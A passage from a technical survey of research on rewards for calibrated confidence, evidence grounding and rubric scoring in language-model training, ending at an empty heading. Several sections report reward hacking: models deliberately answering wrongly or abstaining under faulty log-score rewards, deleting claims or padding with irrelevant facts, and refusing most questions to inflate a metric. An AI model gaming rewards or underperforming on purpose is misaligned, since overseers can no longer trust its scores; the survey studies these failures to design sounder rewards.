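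The way researchers ask for confidence also matters. Damani and colleagues got the RLVR model's confidence by adding a sentence to the end of its output, but they asked for the starting model's confidence in the initial prompt. When they gave the RLVR model the longer prompt with the uncertainty analysis, its ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.39, slightly lower than the starting model's 0.40. It is therefore safer to say that RLVR leaves overconfidence in place, and sometimes adds to it, than to say that it harms calibration.

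Using SeekBench, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made search agents less likely to answer without good evidence. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite conclusion above, because SeekBench measures when an agent chooses to answer, and an agent that chooses well could still claim 100% confidence in everything it says. The trained agents were right only 32% of the time when they answered with good evidence, so 100% confidence would have been far too high.

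A 0/1 reward for correctness can produce both results. Searching again before answering raises the expected reward because it makes a correct answer more likely, but lowering the stated confidence from 100% to 32% doesn't change the reward.

*CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on models that answer from retrieved documents, treats overconfidence and unnecessary abstention as separate faults. The model it examines had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.318 and gave many wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8. To check whether the model abstains on questions it could have answered, the paper measures how often it is right when it does answer the same question. The proposed reward penalizes the gap between confidence and correctness, and separately adjusts the credit for abstaining based on how often the model answers that question correctly.

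### Mathematics and a misleading loss of accuracy

RLCR did less well against the alternatives in mathematics. Damani and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers. RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10, against 72.9% and 0.26 for RLVR. The separate classifier also had an ECE of 0.10, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67.

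The written analyses were part of the problem because they tended to be generic, with little connection to the steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues therefore tried a warm-up before RLCR, fine-tuning the model on 500 of its own solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC to 0.78 and lowered the ECE to 0.08. On unfamiliar datasets it also gave the best ECE of any method, 0.18, but accuracy was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

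Most of the apparent drop in accuracy after the warm-up came from a formatting habit the model learned by training only on mathematics, not from forgotten knowledge, as the researchers first suspected. Its outputs showed that it often worked out the right answer and then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. When the researchers added a line to the prompt telling it not to insert numbers for questions unrelated to mathematics, accuracy recovered to 49.8%. The ECE rose to 0.21 and the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, so the original figures had slightly overstated the model's calibration.

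### Weighting votes by confidence

Calibrated confidence can also improve accuracy when a model answers the same question several times. Suppose that, on the counting question from the first section, three traces end with the answer 47 at 30% confidence and two end with 41 at 60%. The common method of taking the most frequent answer gives 47. Weighting each answer by its confidence gives 47 a total of 0.9 and 41 a total of 1.2, so the model's final answer is 41, which is correct.

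Averaged over seven datasets, this weighting gave the RLCR model higher accuracy than taking a simple majority vote, choosing the single most confident trace, or weighting each trace by how probable the model found its text. Sampling several confidence estimates for one fixed answer and averaging them brought only a modest improvement, because the estimates were usually close together.

The samples can also be used to test coherence without an answer key. If only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar datasets, the model still assigned high confidence to contradictory answers, so its totals exceeded 100%, though by less than the RLVR model's.

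### Confidence as a bet

RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together, while *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains only the confidence, using the log score. The paper describes this as a bet, in which a higher stated confidence is a larger stake on the answer. Raising the confidence from 50% to 90% adds 0.59 to the score if the answer is right and subtracts 1.61 if it is wrong, so it improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 73%.

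As the theory section showed, adding the log score to a correctness reward can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids this by generating the answer first and then treating it as part of the question. The reward applies only to the model's confidence in that fixed answer, given as a whole number from 0 to 10. The method also caps the log score when confidence is close to 0% or 100%.

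The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The figures below also include a trained probe and self-consistency, which measures how often the untrained model repeats an answer across samples.

| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated confidence | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.1% |
| Self-consistency | 0.11 | 0.82 | 62.2% |
| Trained probe | 0.02 | 0.82 | 59.3% |
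| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.02 | 0.86 | 63.1% |

Accuracy stayed the same, as intended, but this also means that the method can't improve a model's answers. The probe was as well calibrated as the trained confidence. For all four other models that Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried, the probe's ECE was lower, by between 0.01 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.13 (Qwen2.5-3B).

Results on other kinds of question were mixed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA it barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29, so a user who took the percentages at face value would have been no better off after training. The AUROC on CommonsenseQA did rise from 0.54 to 0.64, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues reasonably point out that ECE alone would not show this improvement.

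### Separate rewards for right and wrong answers

Freezing the answer isn't the only way to make deliberate errors unprofitable. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* lets the reward for a right answer, f(c), and the reward for a wrong one, g(c), each vary with the stated confidence c. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

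p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c).

For honesty to be the best policy, this must peak at c = p, so its slope there must be zero:

p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p) = 0.

The slope of one reward function therefore determines the slope of the other. At 80% confidence, for example, the reward for a wrong answer must fall four times as fast as the reward for a right answer rises.

A model never gains by giving a wrong answer instead of a correct one if the reward for a correct answer, f(c), is at least as large as the reward for a wrong answer, g(c), at every confidence level c. This generalizes the condition from the theory section. RLCR only just meets it, and doubling the weight of the Brier score or replacing it with the log score violates it.

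The paper tests this with Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two of the source paragraphs removed at random. The table gives accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

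The relative loss is largest on hard questions, as expected if the model gives up when it is unlikely to be right. Late in training, some of its outputs were only "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to nearly zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On ordinary HotpotQA, with no paragraphs removed, neither lowered accuracy by much more than a point.

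Damani and colleagues had seen no such collapse when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the log score on a similar dataset. They suspected that a collapse would depend on the data and the size of the model, which fits these results. A smaller model is right less often, so failing deliberately gives it a higher reward on more questions. Reducing the weight of the log score to about 0.19 kept accuracy close to the level reached when only correctness was rewarded.

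A developer can also choose whether the reward penalizes overstated or understated confidence more. The Brier score penalizes both equally. If the true chance is 50%, stating 70% or 30% loses 0.04. One of the paper's rewards, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), penalizes overstatement more. Under this reward, stating 70% loses 0.055 and stating 30% loses 0.032. Across three small models and several datasets, models trained with rewards that penalize overstatement more tended to be less overconfident than those trained with rewards that penalize understatement more.

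The paper describes accuracy under all of its safe rewards as largely similar to the correctness-only result, but on DeepMath the hybrid reward reached 33.1% on the easier problems, compared with 53.1% for the correctness-only reward. The theory rules out any incentive to be wrong, but it doesn't ensure that training with the reward goes well.

*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) guards against the same loophole with a simpler scheme called C3RL, in which the model marks each answer "certain" or "uncertain". C3RL adds a bonus β to the 0/1 reward if the answer is certain and right or uncertain and wrong, and subtracts β otherwise. An honest attempt with a chance p below one half of being right, marked uncertain, gets p + β(1 − 2p) on average. A deliberate error marked uncertain gets β, which is never more than the honest attempt gets as long as β is at most 0.5. C3RL also penalizes the model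 for failing a question that it used to get right every time. Because it has only two levels of confidence, C3RL has the same weakness as any single threshold.

### Confidence in the reasoning

None of these rewards distinguishes the lucky trace from the sound one if the stated confidence is 95% in both. Lee and Lee try to address this by having the model state two confidences, one in its answer (a) and one in its reasoning (r). Their reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty. After a right answer, the penalty is proportional to (a − r)², so the model loses reward if it states high confidence in the answer but low confidence in the reasoning. After a wrong answer, the penalty is proportional to r².

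The checker doesn't examine the reasoning, so r and a are both self-reports. If the model reports 95% for both in the lucky trace, it gets the same reward as for the sound trace. Lee and Lee's method can therefore help only when the model is already uncertain about its steps.

The penalty also changes what the reward encourages. Suppose both parts of it have a weight of 1. For an answer with chance p, the expected penalty is

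p(a − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is smallest when r = pa. Substituting this leaves p(1 − p)a², a cost that grows with the stated confidence. The best value of a is then p/(1 + p(1 − p)), which is below p. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the model does best by stating 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. The reward is no longer proper, and it favors underconfidence. Smaller weights would make the shift smaller.

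This may be part of the reason why the method works on unfamiliar questions, where models are usually overconfident:

| Model and reward | Familiar accuracy | ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
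| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B (distilled), RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Llama-8B (distilled), RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

For two of the three models, the ECE on unfamiliar questions fell while the AUROC did not change. Lowering confidence on every answer would have this effect, even if the model got no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B is the exception, and its AUROC on familiar questions also rose, from 0.76 to 0.83. For that model, asking about the reasoning seems to have added information.

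The same runs cast some doubt on the claim that RLCR does not reduce accuracy. The Llama model got 59.5% of the familiar questions right when trained with RLVR, seven points more than with RLCR. RL-ARC recovered more than half of the difference.

### Larger models

The models in these training experiments are small. Damani et al., Bani-Harouni et al. and Lee et al. used models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Bani-Harouni et al. say they expect similar results from larger models but lacked the computing power to check.

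Some recent measurements of commercial models suggest that size alone doesn't solve the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age from a piece of writing. The correlation between Claude Fable 5's confidence and being right was only 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave almost the same confidence score every time, about 88 out of 100, which the paper rightly doesn't count as calibration. This is one narrow and unusual task, so the models may do much better on factual questions. The results also don't show what confidence rewards, if any, the models' developers used.

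### What models learn about their own accuracy

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that models trained to state their confidence as a number end up using only a handful of values. The paper instead trains a separate numerical readout, which uses the full range and reached an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.93 in one mathematics run. But if a model has learned to recognize only some of its errors, neither a readout nor a stated percentage will reveal the others.

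Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what that learned signal is. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, without any written reasoning. A linear probe on each model's activations produced the prediction, and supervised training adjusted the probe and a small set of added weights. The questions covered medicine, arithmetic and various academic subjects. For each dataset, the researchers held out whole topics for testing.

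Because the questions were multiple-choice, they could calculate two quantities exactly. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

consistency = 1 − H/ln M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Here is how the two compare for some invented cases with four options:

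| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 40% on the correct option, 20% on each of the others | 0.40 | 0.04 |

In the second case, the model would make the same mistake almost every time, so a prediction would be near zero if it tracked accuracy and high if it tracked consistency.

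Training seemed to work very well at first sight. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test questions rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on average, and it improved for every model and dataset. (The 0.04 is for confidence that the untrained models stated in words, so the comparison also involves a change of method.)

The models' confidence often tracked the consistency of their answers more closely than their accuracy. After training on medical questions, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. It also never went below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was often lower. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

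Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic topics were variations on one another, whereas the medical test topics, such as ophthalmology, were new. To check, they tested each trained model on all the datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and academic ones. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence shifted steadily from tracking accuracy toward tracking consistency as the questions got further from the nearest training questions.

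They interpret this as two different skills. A model can detect how settled it is on an answer, whatever the subject. It can also learn how often it is right on particular kinds of question, as an outside observer could, but this is little help in judging its accuracy on other subjects. The first skill appeared early in training and carried over to new datasets, while the second appeared later and did not carry over.

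Unlike RLCR, the experiment uses no reinforcement learning or chain of reasoning, and the model predicts its accuracy before answering instead of judging an answer it has already written. Reasoning might expose some errors that a quick prediction misses. Still, results from *Rewarding Doubt* point in the same direction. On TriviaQA, counting how often the untrained model repeated an answer gave an AUROC of 0.82, and training the model to state its confidence raised this only to 0.86, so consistency evidently provides much of the available information.

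Consistency across repeated answers is useful information, because competent models tend to be consistent when they are right. But a model can also give some false answers as consistently and confidently as true ones. Calibration training on one subject may not lower its confidence in such errors on another, and asking again will usually produce the same answer. A confidence-weighted vote can't correct these errors either, because nearly all the votes are confident and wrong. To catch them, the model needs outside evidence, such as a document that contradicts its answer.

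## Training experiments: rewarding use of evidence and domain knowledge

Grounding rewards give a model credit during training for claims that outside evidence supports. The idea is older than today's reasoning models. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) traces it to WebGPT, an OpenAI browsing model that learned from human preferences between answers with citations. In another early system, a separate model judged whether each quoted passage supported its claim.

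### Scoring an answer claim by claim

To compute a typical grounding reward, a language model first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. The system then collects passages for each claim, either from the sources the answer cites or from a new search. An LLM judge decides whether the passages support the claim, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number.

Suppose a user gives the model the company report with the misprinted revenue and asks for a short profile of the company. The model's answer makes five claims.

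| Claim | What the report contains | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $4.1 million | The same figure, misprinted | No |
| The company employs 30 people | The same figure | Yes |
| Its head office is in Leeds | The same address | Yes |
| It opened a second factory last year | Nothing about a factory | Yes |
| It has no debt | A bank loan | No |

Three of the five claims have support, so the answer's factual precision (the share of its claims that the evidence supports) is 3/5 = 0.6. If the model deletes the last two claims, precision rises to 3/3 = 1, even though the model has learned nothing about the company and has removed a true fact along with a false one. The misprinted revenue figure still counts as supported.

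Leaving out the false claim about debt helps the user, so a shorter answer isn't necessarily a sign of gaming. But precision doesn't penalize the model for leaving out true claims too, since an answer with a single safe claim also scores 1. The table compares three formulas that researchers have used, where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims.

| Answer | Precision, F/T | Smoothed precision, F/(T + 1) | 1 unless the evidence contradicts something |
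|---|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Last two deleted | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Head office only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All five, plus five supported but irrelevant facts | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0 |

Adding 1 to the denominator removes the advantage of the one-claim answer, but padding the answer then raises the score almost as much as deleting the bad claims. The all-or-nothing formula doesn't reward padding, but it gives full marks to an answer with a single claim. It would also let the model keep the claim about the second factory, because nothing in the report contradicts it.

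*HalluHard* found that a real source may not support the claim attached to it, so a reward for citations also needs to check for support. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* gives each claim a recall score for having the support it needs and a precision score for citing relevant passages. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, and the reward averages the claim scores over the report. Irrelevant sources lower precision, which discourages citation padding. A factual claim with no citation scores 0, but a sentence that needs no citation, such as a transition or a summary, scores 1. Three well-cited claims scoring 1 each and two uncited factual claims average 0.6, and adding five transitional sentences would raise the average to 0.8 if the system counts each as a claim.

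### Deleting false claims

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with the all-or-nothing formula, which they call Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). They took factual prompts from real chats and stored up to ten web pages for each. During training, a larger Qwen model checked each complete response for contradictions with the most relevant passages from those pages.

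They also trained copies of the model on two other rewards: VeriScore, which extracts claims and measures the share that are supported, and a language model's rating of overall quality. In the table, PopQA is a set of short factual questions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses over reference responses.

| Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims in biographies | Wrong answers on PopQA | PopQA accuracy when told to guess | AlpacaEval |
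|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2% | 71.2% | 20.2% | 54.7% |
| Quality rating | 80.4% | 68.8% | 19.2% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 43.6% | 19.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 53.9% |

The biography results closely match the worked example. Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6. This removed about 16 of the 21 bad claims, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

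On PopQA, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions. Its rate of wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points and its rate of right answers by only about two. When told to guess, it did about as well as it had before training, so the reward seems to have changed which answers the model gave without changing its underlying knowledge.

An all-or-nothing reward favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check, an answer with 14 claims passes about 49% of the time and one with 30 claims about 21%. Chen, Asai and colleagues countered this by penalizing the model for departing from its original behavior. When they made the penalty too weak, the model got high rewards for very short, uninformative answers.

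They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%, so the finding that these abilities survived is partly a result of this rule. The VeriScore model lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score, which suggests that the same rule didn't limit its training. The comparison between the two rewards may therefore overstate Binary RAR's advantage.

### Padding an answer with true facts

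In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) aimed to reduce false claims without losing detail. They had found that reasoning models did poorly on long factual answers. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and also gave fewer supported facts.

Their reward for a properly formatted answer is

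F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer over the original model's, otherwise 0).

The three terms cover precision, detail and relevance, and the weights λ and μ set the importance of the last two. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most accurate of its own sampled answers, then applied reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

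| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version that rewarded precision and detail had the best precision and the lowest win rate, because its answers included more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, gave no details of his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. This answer would have scored very highly on a factuality check alone.

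Adding the relevance term to precision fixed most of the problem. That version is the main evidence that a grounding reward can add useful detail, since the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0. The extra claims may be facts that the original model could already produce but left out. Some may also be easy, marginally relevant facts, which a judge comparing whole answers could miss. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that no humans checked the results and that VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final score, although different models did the checking.

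Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method and four others but could not fully reproduce any of them. For the method above, biography precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. But this run used a tenth of the published training and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so it is weak evidence of how the method performs at full strength.

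Their results for two other methods show how easily a score can improve without the answers getting better:

- FAITH trained the model on short answers, and it then gave one-word or one-sentence answers to everything. Its biographies averaged 0.6 claims. Their precision was 37.4%, the highest of any model in the comparison, against 35.1% for the untrained one.
- KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The released model's score on SimpleQA rose from 2.0 to 5.7, but the metric excluded refusals, and the model refused most of the questions.

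Amatya and colleagues also argue that the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* encourages filler, meaning claims that are supported but irrelevant. They show that the reward rises with the amount of filler, and they found filler in 36% of the biographies from the model they trained with it. However, that was at the bottom of the range for the models that answered at length, which all had filler in 36% to 46% of biographies (178 to 223 of 490).

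A model trained with a flawed scorer doesn't necessarily learn to exploit the flaw. *HERALD* (2026), an audit of rewards that require proof of retrieval, recommends testing separately whether the scorer is robust, whether training exposes the model to the weakness, and whether the trained model learns to exploit it. Amatya and colleagues have shown that this scorer is weak, but their short training run shows little sign that the model learned to use filler.

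Measured precision also depends heavily on the choice of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that answered at length, and their ranking changed. A true claim that the article doesn't mention counts as unsupported, so a model trained on this score would learn to repeat what the chosen source covers.

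### Rewarding a connected chain of evidence

For search agents, a reward can also depend on whether the evidence leads to the answer. Suppose the question is where the architect of a museum studied, and the only clue to the museum is that it stands in a certain novelist's birthplace. A careful agent finds the town, the museum, the architect and the university, while a less careful one finds an architect who seems to fit and never checks the link to the novelist. If both name the right university, a 0/1 reward for the final answer would give them the same score.

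Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, have a language model break each training question into single facts of this kind. A fact counts if the agent's final response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and it connects to the answer through other supported facts. The evidence score is the share of facts that pass all three tests. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer earns

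0.7 + 0.3 × (its evidence score / the best evidence score in the group).

A correct answer with no evidence therefore still earns 0.7. The judge reads at most 20 cited pages, which limits the benefit of padding, and it uses only text that the agent retrieved, so invented links don't count as evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that judges that look up citations on the live web can have worse access to evidence over time. Using only the retrieved text also avoids this problem.

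Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, first on example searches and then with reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions. During reinforcement learning, the models could use up to 64,000 tokens per question. The researchers tested them with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The table gives their average accuracy on four search benchmarks.

| Training | 4B, 64k tokens | 4B, 128k tokens | 30B, 64k tokens | 30B, 128k tokens |
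|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Then reward for correct answers | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Then reward for correct answers and evidence | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

The correctness reward helped the agents at the limit used in training, but made them slightly worse than before training when they had more room to search. They had learned to make fewer searches and settle on an answer after checking only the last few clues. SeekBench, which used a less reliable measure, also suggested that training on final answers doesn't teach grounding. With the evidence reward, the agents made more searches as training went on, and accuracy rose in all four columns.

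The agents showed no sign of padding their citations. On questions that every version of the 30-billion-parameter agent could finish within the limit, the number of cited pages rose from 3.5 to 4.3, far below the cap of 20. The number of connected, supported facts rose from 4.0 to 5.2 out of about 10, so roughly half the chain was still missing. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 95% of its decisions about support in a sample of ten traces.

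Removing parts of the reward made the 4-billion-parameter agent worse. Without the test for a connection to the answer, accuracy at the higher limit fell from 36.6% to 31.9%, because the agent learned to find things that matched single clues but were unrelated to its answer. When wrong answers also earned credit for evidence, accuracy fell to 27.1%, lower than before reinforcement learning. In groups with few correct answers, a wrong trace with good citations could score above average, so training made such traces more likely.

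Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reward use of evidence even when the answer is wrong. They score each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. They then add the average score to the reward for the answer, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer whose reasoning only copies sentences from the documents would therefore earn 1, the same as a right answer whose reasoning makes no checkable claims.

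Their method then flips the sign of the push for some sentences. If a trace receives −1.22, any sentence that the evidence supports receives +1.22 instead. In a trace with a positive push, a contradicted sentence receives the negative of that push. Sound steps in a failed trace therefore get credit, which they don't under ordinary GRPO. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better accuracy in mathematics with Qwen and Llama models, so crediting evidence in wrong answers evidently doesn't always cause the harm that Zhang and colleagues saw.

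### Why a correct answer reveals less in medicine and law

Evidence rewards depend on whether a claim has support, not on whether it is the right thing to consider. Choosing the right things to consider falls under knowledge alignment, the behavior with the highest Lift in text models. In mathematics, a 0/1 reward gives some protection against using the wrong framework, because a wrong method seldom produces the right number.

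This protection is weaker in subjects where many questions have only a few possible answers. Suppose a man promises his niece $500 as a gift and then changes his mind. In English and American contract law, she generally can't enforce the promise, because she gave nothing in return. A model might reach the same answer by reasoning that the promise wasn't in writing. It would earn a reward of 1, but the same reasoning would give the wrong answer if he had made the promise in a letter.

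If the wrong principle gives the right verdict in 80% of the training questions, a model that always uses it receives 80% of the available reward. Training can correct this only through the other 20% of questions, and only if the model sometimes tries a better principle.

Medical reasoning can also contain errors that don't change the answer. *MedPRMBench* (2026) sorts clinical reasoning errors into 14 types, including several that tests based on mathematics don't represent, such as missed safety checks, too few alternative diagnoses and advice that doesn't apply to the patient's situation. For example, a model that doesn't check for allergies may still choose the right option on an exam if the patient in the question has none.

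### Separating knowledge from reasoning

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measures knowledge and reasoning separately in medical traces. GPT-4o splits each trace into steps and extracts the fact each step relies on. The system then retrieves the relevant passage from medical textbooks, and GPT-4o checks whether the step agrees with it. The Knowledge Index is the percentage of steps that agree.

The second measure, information gain, tracks how much the steps help a reader reach the correct answer. After each step, an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B estimates the probability of the correct answer given the trace so far. The system converts this probability to perplexity, which is lower when the answer is more probable, and averages the decrease in perplexity over all the steps.

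The averaging creates a problem. The decreases between successive steps add up to the total decrease, so information gain is simply

(perplexity at the start − perplexity at the end) / number of steps.

A trace that lowers perplexity from 4 to 1 scores 1.0 if it takes three steps and 0.5 if it takes six. The measure therefore penalizes longer traces even when they lower perplexity by the same amount.

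The table shows results for models trained by fine-tuning on examples or by reinforcement learning alone. The models in the medical columns started as Qwen2.5-7B, and those in the mathematics columns started as a version of it specialized for mathematics.

| Training | Knowledge Index, medicine | Information gain, medicine | Information gain, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
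| None | 49.7 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 40.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 61.7% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 63.4 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 51.9% |

In *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, reinforcement learning worked better for mathematics and fine-tuning worked better for medicine, where it raised average accuracy by a reported 6.2 points over the starting model and 4.6 over reinforcement learning. The printed averages don't match these differences, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gains. The paper concludes that medicine depends more on knowledge, and that fine-tuning supplies this knowledge but somewhat weakens reasoning. The first claim seems reasonable. The apparent loss in reasoning may mostly reflect longer reasoning, since the paper also finds that fine-tuning adds redundant steps.

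More surprisingly, reinforcement learning alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement in the Knowledge Index. The paper attributes this to training that removed inaccurate and irrelevant knowledge from the traces. The index is a form of precision, so it rises when a model drops two wrong steps out of five, just as the company profile improved when the model deleted two claims. The gain is probably useful, but the model may have no more medical knowledge than before.

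Reinforcement learning can also make things worse. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* gave the same medical training to a version of Qwen already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, which mostly covered mathematics and code.

| Starting model | After fine-tuning: accuracy | Knowledge Index | After reinforcement learning as well: accuracy | Knowledge Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 63.4 | 60.0% | 64.2 |
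| Same model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 56.5 | 31.5% | 54.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised the first model's accuracy by seven points and lowered the second's by almost as much. The paper suggests that earlier training on mathematics and code may conflict with the medical knowledge the model learned later. If so, a reward can strengthen habits from the wrong domain as readily as good ones. But the evidence comes from only two models, and a badly tuned run could produce the same pattern.

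The paper also reports a correlation of 0.998 between the Knowledge Index and accuracy. These four models alone give that correlation if the best model's average accuracy is 54.1%, as the paper's text states. However, that model's five benchmark scores average 60.0%, which lowers the correlation to 0.987. Four related models can't establish how strongly knowledge and accuracy are correlated in general.

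In one of its examples, the distilled model chose the steroid fluorometholone for a patient without considering ketotifen, which would have been better because it has fewer side effects. Every medical fact in the model's reasoning was correct, so a reward based on the Knowledge Index, which counts correct facts, would have given this trace full marks despite the omission.

### Rubrics written by experts

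*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends reinforcement learning to questions without a single checkable answer. In this line of work, each question has its own list of criteria, a judge decides which ones a response meets, and the reward is the share of criteria met. For example, an expert who writes the criteria for a medical question can require the model to consider an alternative drug.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health prompts with criteria from experts, is a common source of such rubrics. Criteria carry positive points for good content and negative points for harmful content. A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. For example, if a user describes sudden chest pain, the rubric might give 7 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking when the pain began and −5 for suggesting a dose of a prescription drug.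 A response that advises emergency care and also suggests a dose scores (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2, compared with 0.7 if it leaves out the dose.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a second scoring system, in which the model earns the 5 points by leaving out the harmful advice. The response that suggests the dose scores 7/15 = 0.47, and the one that doesn't scores 12/15 = 0.80. Suggesting the dose therefore lowers the score by 0.33, compared with 0.50 under the original system. Scores are also higher overall, because the model gets credit for avoiding things it would rarely have done anyway.

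Criteria that reward including something can lead a model to cover as many points as possible. They make up 90.2% of the paper's own medical rubrics and 76.1% of HealthBench's. The paper's findings on reward hacking held for both sets, but the effects were weaker on HealthBench, which the paper links to its more balanced mix of criteria. Rubrics with more criteria about what to leave out may therefore be harder to game, though the two sets could differ in other ways.

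A model trained with a rubric can also learn the preferences of the people who wrote it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench prompts and evaluates them on the other 1,000. This fairly tests whether training works on new prompts. But both sets come from the same benchmark, so a higher score could mean that the models give better medical answers, that they have learned what HealthBench's experts look for, or both.

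### Rewards based on clinical guidelines

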